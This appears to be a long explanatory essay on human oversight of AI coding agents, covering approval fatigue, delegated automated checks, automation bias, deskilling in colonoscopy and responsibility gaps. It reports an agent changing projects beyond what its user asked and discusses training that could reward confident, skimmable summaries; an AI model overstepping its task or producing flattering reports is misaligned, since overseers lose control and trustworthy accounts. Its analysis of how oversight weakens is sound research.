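Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users who still received requests approved 97% of them. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. One explanation is approval fatigue, in which people are asked so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

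Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study that tested whether people notice a harmful request. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% for dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% for those that came after 50 or more other requests.

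The testers were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline over a session. Testers who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so careless people may have been overrepresented late in the sessions.

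However, developers' own accounts suggest that fatigue is real. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would have the agent generate the code, test that it worked and ship it without reading it.

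About three-quarters of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests that would let an agent change or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These rules of thumb may direct attention where it is needed, but they may also fail when a harmful command looks routine. The survey can't show how often that happens because it relied on self-reports.

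Approval fatigue affects more than one company's product. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine compares people overseeing agents to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but eventually miss a real emergency after weeks of false ones. He expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to go from doing a good job to doing a poor one "pretty quickly".

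### Is oversight disappearing or moving?

Users may be approving fewer actions because they find oversight tedious and are giving it up, or because they are shifting it from single actions to plans and interruptions, where their attention is more useful. In February, Anthropic favoured the second, more optimistic interpretation, arguing that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

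The best evidence that oversight is moving is how often users reject plans. Claude Code can present a plan before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This shows that many users are making a real choice, though they often reject a plan just to improve it, so not every rejection catches a bad plan. One plan can determine dozens of later actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found a similar division of labour. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change.

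That study also suggests that people who delegate the details aren't necessarily lazy or ignorant. It used an AI model to rate each user's apparent expertise in their task. Claude took about 12 actions after a typical instruction from an expert and about 5 after one from a novice, and sessions with experts succeeded more often. Experts may know how to give instructions that an agent can follow for a long time without help.

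The rise in interruptions is harder to interpret. Anthropic takes it as a sign of active monitoring, and it is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop watching. But interruptions are far rarer than the approvals they are supposed to replace. According to the later study, a typical session had about four turns, with about ten actions per turn. If the same averages apply to experienced users, interrupting 9% of turns means interrupting about once every 110 actions, or once every three sessions. Users supplied missing technical information or corrected something in only about a third of interruptions. Other interruptions happened because Claude was slow or because users wanted to take the next step themselves. The February study also reports averages for groups of users, so it doesn't show that the people who stopped approving actions were the ones who interrupted more.

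Someone who closely watches an agent that makes no mistakes has no reason to interrupt it, so a low interruption rate doesn't prove neglect. Researchers have to ask or observe people to know whether they are watching. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents while they worked, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. This was partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When they did notice a mistake during a run, some found that correcting the agent didn't work and had to stop it and start again.

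Many of these developers also treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One said he didn't care what happened in between. This weakens the argument from plans, because approving a plan gives people control over the outcome only if the agent follows it or somebody notices when it doesn't. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he gave an agent access to his whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but he hadn't asked for.

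Reviewing an agent's work afterward could catch such changes, and 73.9% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they review an agent's changes by hand. But Salerno and colleagues also cite a study by Gao and others, which found that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written with AI received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone, and that developers accepted them faster. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said an agent's code is hard to review because there is a lot of it, they didn't write it, and each correction may alter other parts they have already read.

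The figures for agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models also support the pessimistic interpretation. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which explains the difference but still leaves people less involved in the work that is hardest to get right.

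The evidence suggests that users have kept much of their control over goals and general approach but given up most of their control over individual actions. They may have lost less protection than the number of approvals suggests. If the test result is representative, users who approve each action stop only about one in seven dangerous commands, so switching approval off removes only that much protection. It is unclear whether plans, interruptions and reviews make up for this loss, because nobody has measured how many harmful actions they prevent.

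### Delegating the check

In the August test, an automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and Anthropic made it the default for most subscribers that month. In October, the company announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. By early December, the Claude Code documentation page *Choose a permission mode* described the automated check as the built-in default, with manual approval still available.

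The case suggests a pattern that could recur wherever people supervise machines. An agent asks for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. Someone then tests them and finds that they miss dangerous actions, which becomes a reason to delegate the checking too. Each step is reasonable, and the last may well make users safer. It would be hard to defend a company that knew its users caught so few dangerous commands and still relied on them.

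But the poor result depends partly on how the company designed the job. Anthropic says that permission requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. The test compared an automated check with people in roughly that position, so it shows that a machine checks better than a tired person who is asked about everything. People might still check well if they saw five important requests a day, had time to consider them and knew what each action would do, but the test didn't cover those conditions.

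Asking people less often doesn't guarantee better oversight either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. Some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow, while others approved actions one by one or left them to an automated reviewer. The rules stopped fewer excessive actions than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and most of the excessive actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them.

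The change of default also changed who delegates. Previously, users who wanted fewer requests had to change a setting, write a rule or click "don't ask again". Now users who want to approve each action have to choose that, unless they or their organisation had already set a default. Feng and colleagues argue that how independently an agent acts is a design decision, and here Anthropic made it for a large number of people at once. Users formally keep the choice, since they can reverse it with a keystroke, but many people never change a default.

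Users' earlier approvals also should not be taken as consent. Salerno and colleagues warn designers of systems that learn from past decisions not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. If a developer approves 500 commands without reading them, her approvals don't show that she judged the agent trustworthy.

### Approval as a formality

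Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that approval can become a formality even when people sincerely intend to oversee an agent. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal while watching for the agent's mistakes. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than users can examine them, so they fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose track of what the agent is doing and become less able to step in, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

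Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could also affect how agents develop. Companies may treat a user's approval as evidence that an agent did well and use it to train later versions. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce more such summaries and make careful checking even less likely. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't document a case of it.

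The August test supports only part of their diagnosis. Testers did worse later in a session, as expected if approving requests tires people. But that decline could disappear after a night's sleep, so it is not evidence that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of ability.

Their remedies aim to make the human a better overseer instead of replacing the human:

- **Friction at important moments:** users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about what their approval assumes.
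- **Selective sign-off:** the agent asks only about decisions that need human judgement, and presents related changes together.
- **Breaks and rotation:** nobody approves actions for hours on end, and people regularly do some of the work without AI.
- **Separate roles:** the person who approves an output is not the one who benefits from its approval.
- **Planted errors:** the organisation inserts known mistakes to see whether reviewers notice them, much as Anthropic's test did.

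Anthropic would probably also support selective sign-off, because it has advised policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. The two sides differ more over what to do when people check badly. Anthropic's solution is to have people do much less of the checking, while Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to change the conditions that made people bad at it. An organisation could do both by leaving routine actions to an automated check and giving people time to examine the few that matter most.

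Some of the remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that measuring how carefully employees review things is a form of surveillance. Separating roles is impossible for someone who works alone, and otherwise it takes up other people's time. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Senior engineers have more expertise, but they can also tire of approving changes if they receive hundreds of them.

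Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Many Claude Code users have adapted by switching off approval requests.

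Better explanations and records may not solve the problem if people don't read them. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of developers asked for a lasting record of what the agent had done, but 42.1% said they sometimes skip the reasoning that agents already display, because of time, fatigue or the amount of information. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation helps only those who still have the attention to assess it. Keeping a person in the process who can't realistically assess anything may satisfy a rule that requires human oversight, or give the organisation someone to blame, without making the system safer.

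### What the user still decides

A Claude Code user who no longer approves individual actions still chooses the task and decides whether to use the result. She can also reject the plan, stop the agent, or forbid particular actions in advance. Some actions require her approval even when she has switched approval prompts off, including certain commands that would delete critical files. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

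*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, concludes that human involvement shifts towards deciding what to delegate, when to intervene and what to check. These powers are considerable, but most of them require a person to know something about the work. Before giving agents more independence, the developers wanted them to be reliable, stay within limits, and act in ways that people can observe and reverse. Each of these properties helps people who have stopped approving actions to recover from a mistake, if they recognise it.

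Some developers go on reading everything partly to keep that ability. One person interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues approves every line of code for serious projects because his colleagues make decisions that rely on him knowing exactly how it works. Others would like to be consulted less often but still understand the code. *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for agents that adjust how often they consult their users, includes a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Of these, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, but 12 worried that they were losing their understanding of the code.

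## Deference to machine advice and the loss of skill

A developer who no longer understands her code can ask an agent to explain it, but she then has to trust the explanation as well as the code. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), an interview study of software engineering students, describes a similar case in which a student could not work out why something was wrong and turned to a new AI model, which gave a concise explanation. That fixed the problem, but the student could not have diagnosed it alone.

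People who delegate a task to a machine still need some skill at it, because they may have to judge whether the machine has done it well or take the task back. Yet delegating can cause deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use after someone or something else takes over a task. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that acts of delegation may each be reasonable even though together they wear the skill away.

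### Offloading, justified reliance and deference

A decorator who asks a chatbot how much paint a room needs may leave the arithmetic to it but still estimate by eye, so that she would notice if it told her to buy 40 litres for a small bathroom. Psychologists call this offloading, and the software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, describes it as "still owning the answer". She may instead stop estimating because the chatbot's figures were right for the last 50 rooms. This is justified reliance, because she has good evidence that the chatbot is reliable even though she no longer assesses each answer. Or she may buy whatever the chatbot tells her to, without making an estimate or knowing how accurate it has been.

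In the last two cases she defers, because she adopts the machine's answer without assessing it. Deference can therefore be reasonable, but it is a mistake when a person has no good reason to trust the machine on this kind of question, or ignores a reason to doubt this answer.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. It leads people to act on bad advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the machine did not point them out (errors of omission). The students who overlooked circuit-board defects that a robot had left unmarked made errors of omission. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe something broader, "cognitive surrender", in which people stop deliberating and treat the AI's judgement as their own.

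### Following a chatbot that is often wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people think of 10.

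Participants with access to a chatbot could use it as much as they liked, and opened it for just over half the questions. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time. Otherwise it confidently gave the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation.

Study 1 compared people with and without the chatbot. Study 2 tested the effect of a 30-second time limit. In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right.

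| Group | Accuracy without the chatbot | Accuracy when it was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Wrong answers followed, if consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

Across all three studies, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. Payment and feedback made participants more careful, though the experiment can't show which mattered more. Feedback also showed them how unreliable the chatbot was. Even so, participants who received payment and feedback did about 19 percentage points worse with wrong advice than without the chatbot, compared with about 12 points for those who received neither. They had become better at answering alone, so following wrong advice reduced their performance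 more.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, those with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. They received no feedback, so they could have noticed the errors only by checking.

The rate at which participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers probably overstates how often they stopped thinking. These were mistakes people are prone to make anyway, and participants without the chatbot got more than half the questions wrong. Someone who read "10 cents" and agreed may have thought about the question and made the usual mistake. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. But a chatbot that was wrong half the time still left people slightly more accurate overall than having none, since the average of 71.0% and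 31.5% is about 51%.

Participants may also have already had a reasonable trust in chatbots, which usually do much better than this on short reasoning questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) has the same problem. Its experiments found that wrong advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when they were paid for accuracy. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI's advice is usually right.

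### When following the machine pays

Suppose a woman gets 46 out of 100 questions right on her own, about the same as participants without a chatbot in Study 1. If she always follows a machine's answers instead, she gets as many right as it does, so she does better whenever it gets more than 46 right.

Now suppose that she can detect half of the machine's mistakes and answers those questions herself with her usual accuracy. If the machine gets 40 right, she detects 30 of its 60 mistakes and answers about 14 of them correctly. Her total is 54, which is more than either would get alone. With this ability, she benefits from a machine that gets only about 30 questions right.

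But people who look for mistakes also reject some right answers. The last column of the table shows what happens if she rejects a tenth of the machine's right answers and replaces them with her own.

| Machine's score alone | She always follows | She detects half its mistakes | She also rejects a tenth of its right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 54 | 52 |
| 60 | 60 | 69 | 66 |
| 90 | 90 | 92 | 87 |

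With the best machine, her judgement now makes the result worse. Overruling it improves the result only if she rejects fewer than 5 of its 90 right answers. The example may also overstate her accuracy on the questions the machine gets wrong, because those may be harder than average for her too.

Suppose she follows this machine for years and her skill declines, so that she detects only a fifth of its mistakes and would get only 30 questions right on her own. Assuming she rejects no right answers, her score with the machine falls from about 92 to about 91, a drop nobody is likely to notice. But on a day when the machine is unavailable, she gets 30 right instead of 46.

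### Bainbridge's ironies

Industrial psychologists noticed this problem long before chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators of automated factories and aircraft. Designers often see operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and usually have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

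Taking over from an automated system is hard because something has already gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that maintained it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly in a few moves, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The out-of-practice operator may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the last correction.

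Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn how the plant was behaving, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no time to do this.

Watching the system doesn't replace practice. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators are also asked to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

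The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge reports a concern that early automated plants depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. She suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practice on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched to manual at night unless a manager was present.

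*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a study of how firms can keep workers skilled enough to step in, notes that such practice reduces output when the worker performs below the AI's standard. The firm loses this output every week but benefits only if the system fails, so a manager might cut the practice.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), research by Casner and colleagues in 2014 found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to decline, so the finding supports much of the argument but corrects the part about manual skills. If the pilots are typical, people may keep their manual skills but lose the judgement about when to use them.

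### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

The most discussed evidence about current AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. As part of a trial, the date of each examination determined whether the system was on, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

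The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

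Three months seems very little time to lose a skill that someone has practised for 28 years, especially if they still work without AI on some days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the system and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, they had lost a habit of paying attention, which they might recover much faster than a lost skill.

The AI may also not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have worked under more pressure, and the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

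*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also reports the criticism that other measures of detection did not decline significantly. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, but these were rare.

The AI-assisted results are also puzzling. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of assisted examinations, a higher rate than they achieved without help in those months but a lower one than before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had declined from using it. A simpler possible explanation is that a smaller share of the later patients had adenomas.

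Later research has not reproduced the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Afterwards it was 36.3%, not significantly higher than at the start.

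Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this explanation less convincing. It found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI at a centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. However, doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

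*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. There is little sign so far of a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors, although a study of only six such doctors could miss a small loss.

### Skills that people never learn

Beginners face a different risk, because they may rely on a machine before they have learned the skill. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. Most of those late in their careers chose to stop using it, because they found its false alarms distracting and doubted that it helped. Doctors early in their careers often responded to every alert. If this pattern is common, doctors delegate most when they still need practice, and the most skilled doctors are the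 least likely to lose their skill.

An editorial described in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) warns that trainees could come to depend on AI, and that it could hide their weaknesses until it is removed. The Norwegian results offer some reassurance, since the less experienced doctors performed no worse after using AI. But three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study.

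Experiments outside medicine give more reason for concern. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI, but afterwards they did worse on their own and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers and don't gain the experience of working through difficulties. The trials measured the effect soon after people used AI, and it might fade.

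How people use AI help seems to affect how much they learn. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used it passively. Trying a problem before comparing answers with the AI gives a beginner practice that pasting in the solution does not.

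### Losses that may be worth accepting

Whether the doctor finds the adenoma matters much more to a patient than whether the doctor could have found it without help. Calafiore reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The share in which doctors found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI system, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at hospitals that did not. If doctors have the AI for every examination, patients might reasonably accept a small loss of unassisted skill in return for such a gain. On the Polish figures, though, the trade would be a bad one, because doctors found no more adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months before.

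Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. People can lose some skills without missing them, as most sailors have lost the ability to steer by the stars.

Delegation can also make room for other skills. *Brainrot* describes a trial with almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which those with AI did better on data science tasks than those without. An ability that depends on access to AI is still useful, but it doesn't help anyone check the AI or manage without it. Bainbridge cites research in which pilots planned more thoroughly during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was on, perhaps because they didn't have to fly while planning. But when the weather or other outside conditions were abnormal, they planned less thoroughly with the autopilot on.

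### Taking the task back in time

A practical way to decide which skills to maintain is to ask whether the person could take the task back in the time an emergency allows. Bainbridge distinguishes failures by how much time they leave:

- **The system can stop safely and cheaply.** It should shut itself down, and nobody needs to take over.
- **The process can wait for several minutes.** An operator has time to work out what is happening and act.
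- **The failure is faster, but not immediate.** Operators may gain time with responses that they have practised very often on a realistic simulator.
- **The failure takes a few seconds.** Only a reliable automatic response will help. If engineers can't provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the process.

The same machine can pass this test in one setting and fail it in another. A doctor whose colonoscopy system breaks down is already holding the instrument and looking at the screen, and can finish the examination or repeat it another day. A shop manager whose ordering software fails on Friday may have until Monday to place her orders, which is enough if she still knows roughly what sells and which suppliers to call. A developer whose payment site crashes because of an agent's code has only minutes. That is probably too little time to understand code she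 has never read, but she doesn't need to if she can restore the previous version.

Switching the machine off now and then to see how people manage is safer than relying on their own impression of whether they would pass. Shaw and Nave's participants felt more confident when using a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and the woman in the example would see almost no change in her results as her skill declined. People who manage badly can practise more, find a safe way to stop the system, or arrange for somebody who still does the task to take over.

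The test works less well for slow failures. Bainbridge warns that an automatic system can compensate for a fault, and so hide it, until the process is out of control. She recommends designing systems to fail obviously. Ordering software that buys slightly too much fruit each week never causes an emergency. The manager could correct it in an afternoon, but only if she still knows how much fruit the shop should normally throw away.

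## Who is responsible when a machine decides

A shop manager who no longer knows how much fruit her shop should throw away may not notice that her ordering software buys too much. If apples rot every week, the fault may lie with her, with the company that sold her the software, or with an owner who left her no time to check it. Some philosophers think that as machines choose more of their own actions, they may also cause harms that somebody ought to answer for, although nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

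### What makes a person responsible

The word "responsible" has several meanings. *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (Coeckelbergh and Loh, 2020) points out that we can call the sun responsible for melting candle wax, but only in the sense that it causes the melting. A morally responsible person can fairly be praised or blamed, and other people can ask them to account for what they did. In the paper's example, a thief answers to a judge for stealing a book because the theft wronged the book's owner.

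Moral responsibility usually requires control and knowledge. Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that to be responsible, people must know the particular facts surrounding their action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. What people ought to have known also counts. A driver who hasn't had his brakes checked for ten years can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know they were worn. Control and knowledge both come in degrees, so Coeckelbergh and Loh argue that responsibility does too.

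A person can be legally responsible for something without being morally responsible for it, and vice versa. In many places, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if she took every reasonable precaution. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend may deserve blame without owing anything legally.

Blame and liability concern things that have already happened, but people also have a duty to guard against future harm. Someone who inherits an old dam isn't to blame for its cracks but still has to get them repaired. Similarly, even if nobody is to blame for a machine's mistake, it may be clear who should prevent another.

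### The argument for a gap

Matthias thinks it is usually clear who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it, and she accepts responsibility by using it as the manual describes. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is at fault. A technician who steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, might lose it in a hole despite doing nothing wrong, and society bears the loss.

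Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which ground is easy to cross. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say that she never told it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on images it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also imagines a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The delay isn't a manufacturing defect either, because systems that learn by trial and error have to make some errors.

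His argument has three premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. If a machine changes its own rules while in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict its behaviour well enough to have that control.
3. Society will not give up such machines.

If these are all true, machines will cause more and more harm for which nobody is responsible.

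Today's AI agents don't quite fit the second premise. A language model learns during training, and its developer normally fixes its parameters before release, so the developer can test the same model that users will get. But users give agents so many different instructions, on so many websites, that no set of tests can cover them all. Developers therefore still can't predict everything an agent will do.

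Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The designers** built the aircraft to choose for itself, and could not predict or control its choices.
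- **The commanding officer** ordered its use but did not determine what it attacked. In a passage that Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the classic statement of the argument, Sparrow objects that blaming officers would sometimes make them entirely responsible for actions they had no control over.
- **The machine** cannot suffer punishment, so holding it responsible makes no sense.

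Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He argues that even an enemy deserves that much respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, whereas Matthias thinks that society can't realistically avoid learning machines.

Responsibility depends largely on how independent the machine is. Sparrow is concerned with weapons that act on their own goals, and says that existing missiles that only find their way to a target raise no new ethical questions. He doesn't claim that any existing machine acts on its own goals. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges his view that nobody can punish a machine.

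### Do people really lack control?

Matthias may require too much control before holding someone responsible. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment run by a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even if nobody could have predicted it, because choosing to take the risk is enough. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a company might be responsible for selling learning lifts without adequate warnings. He sets this aside as a different point, but if so, the stranded executive could hold the company responsible.

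The communication scholar Martin Hilbert similarly argues that people can be responsible for known kinds of failure without being able to predict every output, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. He proposes tracing five layers of human choice: the system's objective, its training, where a business deploys it and with what safeguards, what the user asks for, and how people monitor it afterwards.

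Nyholm's main objection is that cars and military robots don't act independently. He compares them to a small child. A child who plays with her toys pursues her own goal, even if her parents are watching. But if a parent tells her to rake leaves and supervises her, the two are collaborating under the parent's authority, even though the child does most of the raking. Nyholm also imagines an adult who gets a child to help rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the adult started and supervised the robbery.

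In Nyholm's view, responsibility for an automated car lies with the people who choose its destination and can stop or change it, but who they are varies. In February 2016, a Google test car hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. Three months later, a man died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, collided with a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla replied that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm thinks Tesla's position makes sense if the driver actively supervises the car, and Google's makes sense if engineers monitor the car's performance and update it. To find the responsible people, he asks who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works.

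Nyholm's bank robbery example does not fully support his conclusion, because the adult planned the robbery. If the child throws stones at the neighbour's greenhouse while raking leaves, the parent may be to blame for not watching, or for ignoring earlier signs that the child liked throwing stones, but is not guilty of smashing the greenhouse. When an agent does something its user never wanted, the user's position is closer to this parent's than to the robber's.

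People may also supervise a system in name only. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, though they could have refused all of them. Nyholm describes a related argument by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who think that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that passengers can't be expected to stay alert for them. They would make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. Nyholm accepts that machines beyond human control could create real gaps in responsibility, and does not try to settle how users and manufacturers should share it.

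Still, designers and users rarely have no control. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, the security executive Loris Degioanni argues that an agent that seems independent is often filling in what its instructions left out. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. Blaming these companies would make little sense unless they could have acted differently, at least by selling safer machines.

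### Would a gap matter?

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that includes asking for reasons and demanding better conduct, as well as blaming people, and he thinks it can accommodate new kinds of machine. If a lift strands someone, for example, the building's owner can explain what happened and have the lift adjusted. Blame is only one response to harm, as Tigard points out. But if the victim is right to think that somebody ought to deserve blame, and nobody does, the other responses don't close that gap.

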